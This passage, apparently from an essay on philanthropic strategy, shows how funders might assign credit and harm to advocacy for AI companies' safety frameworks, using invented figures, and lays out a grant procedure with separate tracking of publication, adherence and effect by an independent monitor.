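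The next table scores the three goals with invented figures. It splits the goal of pushing companies to build safeguards into safeguards they already have and safeguards they may build later. In the row for the law, "text" and "adherence" refer to the law itself.

| Result | Share | Text | Adherence | In force | Effect in units | Credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguards already built | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | 40 | 3.6 |
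| Safeguards still to come | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 2.7 |
| A law based on company practice | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | – | 100 | 2.4 |
| Shared knowledge of the risks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – | 10 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **9.6** |

If the evaluator applied the 0.5 for durability to every row, the total would fall to about 6.2. The advocates would then lose more than a third of their credit because companies might later change documents that have already had their effect.

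### Subtracting the harm

Frameworks can also do damage, most likely by giving false assurance. A government may regulate less, an employee may join a company, or a customer may ask fewer questions because they believe a safeguard exists. Some people say they made career decisions because of Anthropic's promise to pause. The egg campaigns had a milder version of this problem when the Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever even though hardly any of the company's eggs in Asia were cage-free.

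This harm needs its own line in the calculation, because it grows as adherence falls. A framework that a company follows gives people accurate assurance, and a framework that nobody follows misleads everyone who trusts it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people relax because of a framework, a 40% chance that the company doesn't follow it, and a loss of 100 units if both happen. With the same 0.3 share of the cause, the advocates are responsible for

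0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 2.4 units of harm

which reduces their total from 9.6 to 7.2. The loss would have to reach 400 units to cancel everything they had achieved. Someone who thinks that voluntary pledges delayed a much better law might consider a loss of that size realistic. The evaluator can enter the delay as another harm, with its own probability, but should make sure that it isn't already part of the loss from false assurance.

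No study has measured how much false assurance safety frameworks create. A funder could learn a little by asking legislators and new employees what they think a company has promised and comparing their answers with the text of its framework.

### Why a grade is not a probability

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which measures how fully it covers a checklist. The score doesn't estimate the chance that the framework would prevent a catastrophe, and the researchers never claimed that it did, so an evaluator can't use 0.34 as a number for the strength of the text.

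Changing the weights would change Anthropic's score without changing the danger from its models. If risk governance, its best dimension, counted for half the total instead of a quarter and the other three dimensions shared the rest, Anthropic would score about 39%. If risk analysis and evaluation, its worst, counted for half, it would score about 30%.

Multiplying two such figures is even more misleading. Wang and colleagues gave companies an average of 53% on their White House commitments, and 0.34 × 0.53 is 0.18. That product combines the completeness of one company's document with the average amount of evidence that sixteen companies had published about different promises, so it shouldn't be read as an 18% probability.

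Grades are still useful for comparing texts and finding gaps. To turn a grade into a factor, the evaluator has to forecast a specific event. For example, if a model crosses this threshold next year and the company does exactly what the clause says, how likely is the resulting safeguard to stop a determined amateur? A low grade for safeguards is a reason to lower that estimate, but there is no formula for how much.

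A company's own record is better evidence of adherence, but there is very little of it. Suppose five clauses have come due and the company has kept three. An evaluator who started by treating every possible rate as equally likely could be 90% confident only that the company's true rate of adherence is between about 27% and 85%. Narrowing that range would take many more due dates, so someone should be recording the results.

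### A procedure for funders

Funders can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding what would count as success before they make a grant, and by recording it in a dated document so that it is hard to misremember.

Take an invented grant of $1 million over two years. The advocate will try to persuade one frontier developer to give six months' public notice before it loosens any clause in its framework. Before paying, the funder writes down what it expects:

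- The company has a 40% chance of adopting the notice period with the grant, and a 10% chance without it.
- If it adopts the notice period, there is a 70% chance that it will respect it the first time it wants to loosen something.
- If it does, there is a 20% chance that the delay will change the outcome, for example because the company keeps a safeguard it would otherwise have dropped.

The grant therefore raises the chance of a real effect by about four percentage points:

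(0.4 − 0.1) × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.042

The funder can now ask whether a 4.2% chance of that effect is worth $1 million, and whether another grant would achieve more. Coefficient Giving could do this without changing its habits much, since Berger says its grantmaking staff already make and track predictions about the main outcomes of the grants they approve. Over many grants, the funder would learn whether events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

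The funder should record publication, adherence and effect as separate results, each with its own evidence.

| Result | What the funder needs to see | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The notice period in the framework, worded so that an outsider could tell if the company broke it | Within a year |
| Adherence | A looser clause that the company announced six months before it took effect | At the next loosening, which may not come during the grant |
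| Effect | A safeguard that survived because of the notice, with minutes, drafts or interviews to support the claim | Possibly years later |

If a company publishes the clause, the advocate gets credit for publication only. If the company never loosens anything in its framework during the grant, the funder should leave the adherence line blank, because nobody has tested the promise.

The grant should pay for someone to collect this evidence. Compassion in World Farming, which campaigns for cage-free pledges, estimated that winning a pledge accounts for half of an organisation's costs and following up for the other half. On that basis, the funder would spend $500,000 on persuading the company and $500,000 on checking what it did.

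The money for checking should go to an organisation that didn't ask for the promise. The Open Wing Alliance tracks pledges it campaigned for, and METR counts frameworks of a kind it proposed. Both have been useful, but an advocate that reports a broken pledge is also reporting that it achieved less than it had seemed to. The monitor would save every version of the framework, compare the clauses, keep a list of due dates and ask the company for evidence when each date arrived. It should also be free to publish bad news without the funder's or the company's approval.

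The funder then sets a review for month 18, early enough to plan for the end of the grant. It should hold an extra review if the company revises its framework, announces that a model has crossed a threshold or reports a serious incident. Companies have changed clauses shortly before those clauses would have applied, so an annual review could miss the most important moment.

Finally, the funder states which findings will lead to which decision.

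| What the review finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| The company adopted the notice period, a loosening came up, and the company waited | Renew, and try to persuade a second company |
| The company adopted the notice period, but has not yet tried to loosen anything | Renew the monitoring only |
| The company refused, or adopted wording too vague to check | Redirect the money to a campaign for a notice period in law |
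| The company loosened a clause without notice | Redirect the money to the legal campaign, and publish what happened |
| The company would have adopted the notice period anyway | Stop funding the advocacy |
| The advocate or the company won't let the monitor see the evidence | End the grant |

Redirecting the money toward legislation is realistic, since a campaign could ask California to make companies explain changes to their frameworks before they make them, instead of up to 30 days afterwards.

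A funder should renew a grant only if the next $1 million looks worth spending, even if the last $1 million was well spent. Early egg campaigns won pledges cheaply from companies that were willing to make them, and Open Philanthropy later judged that further money for farm animal welfare would achieve about a fifth as much per dollar as the average in Šimčikas's analysis. An AI funder could also get less per dollar once the most willing companies have agreed.
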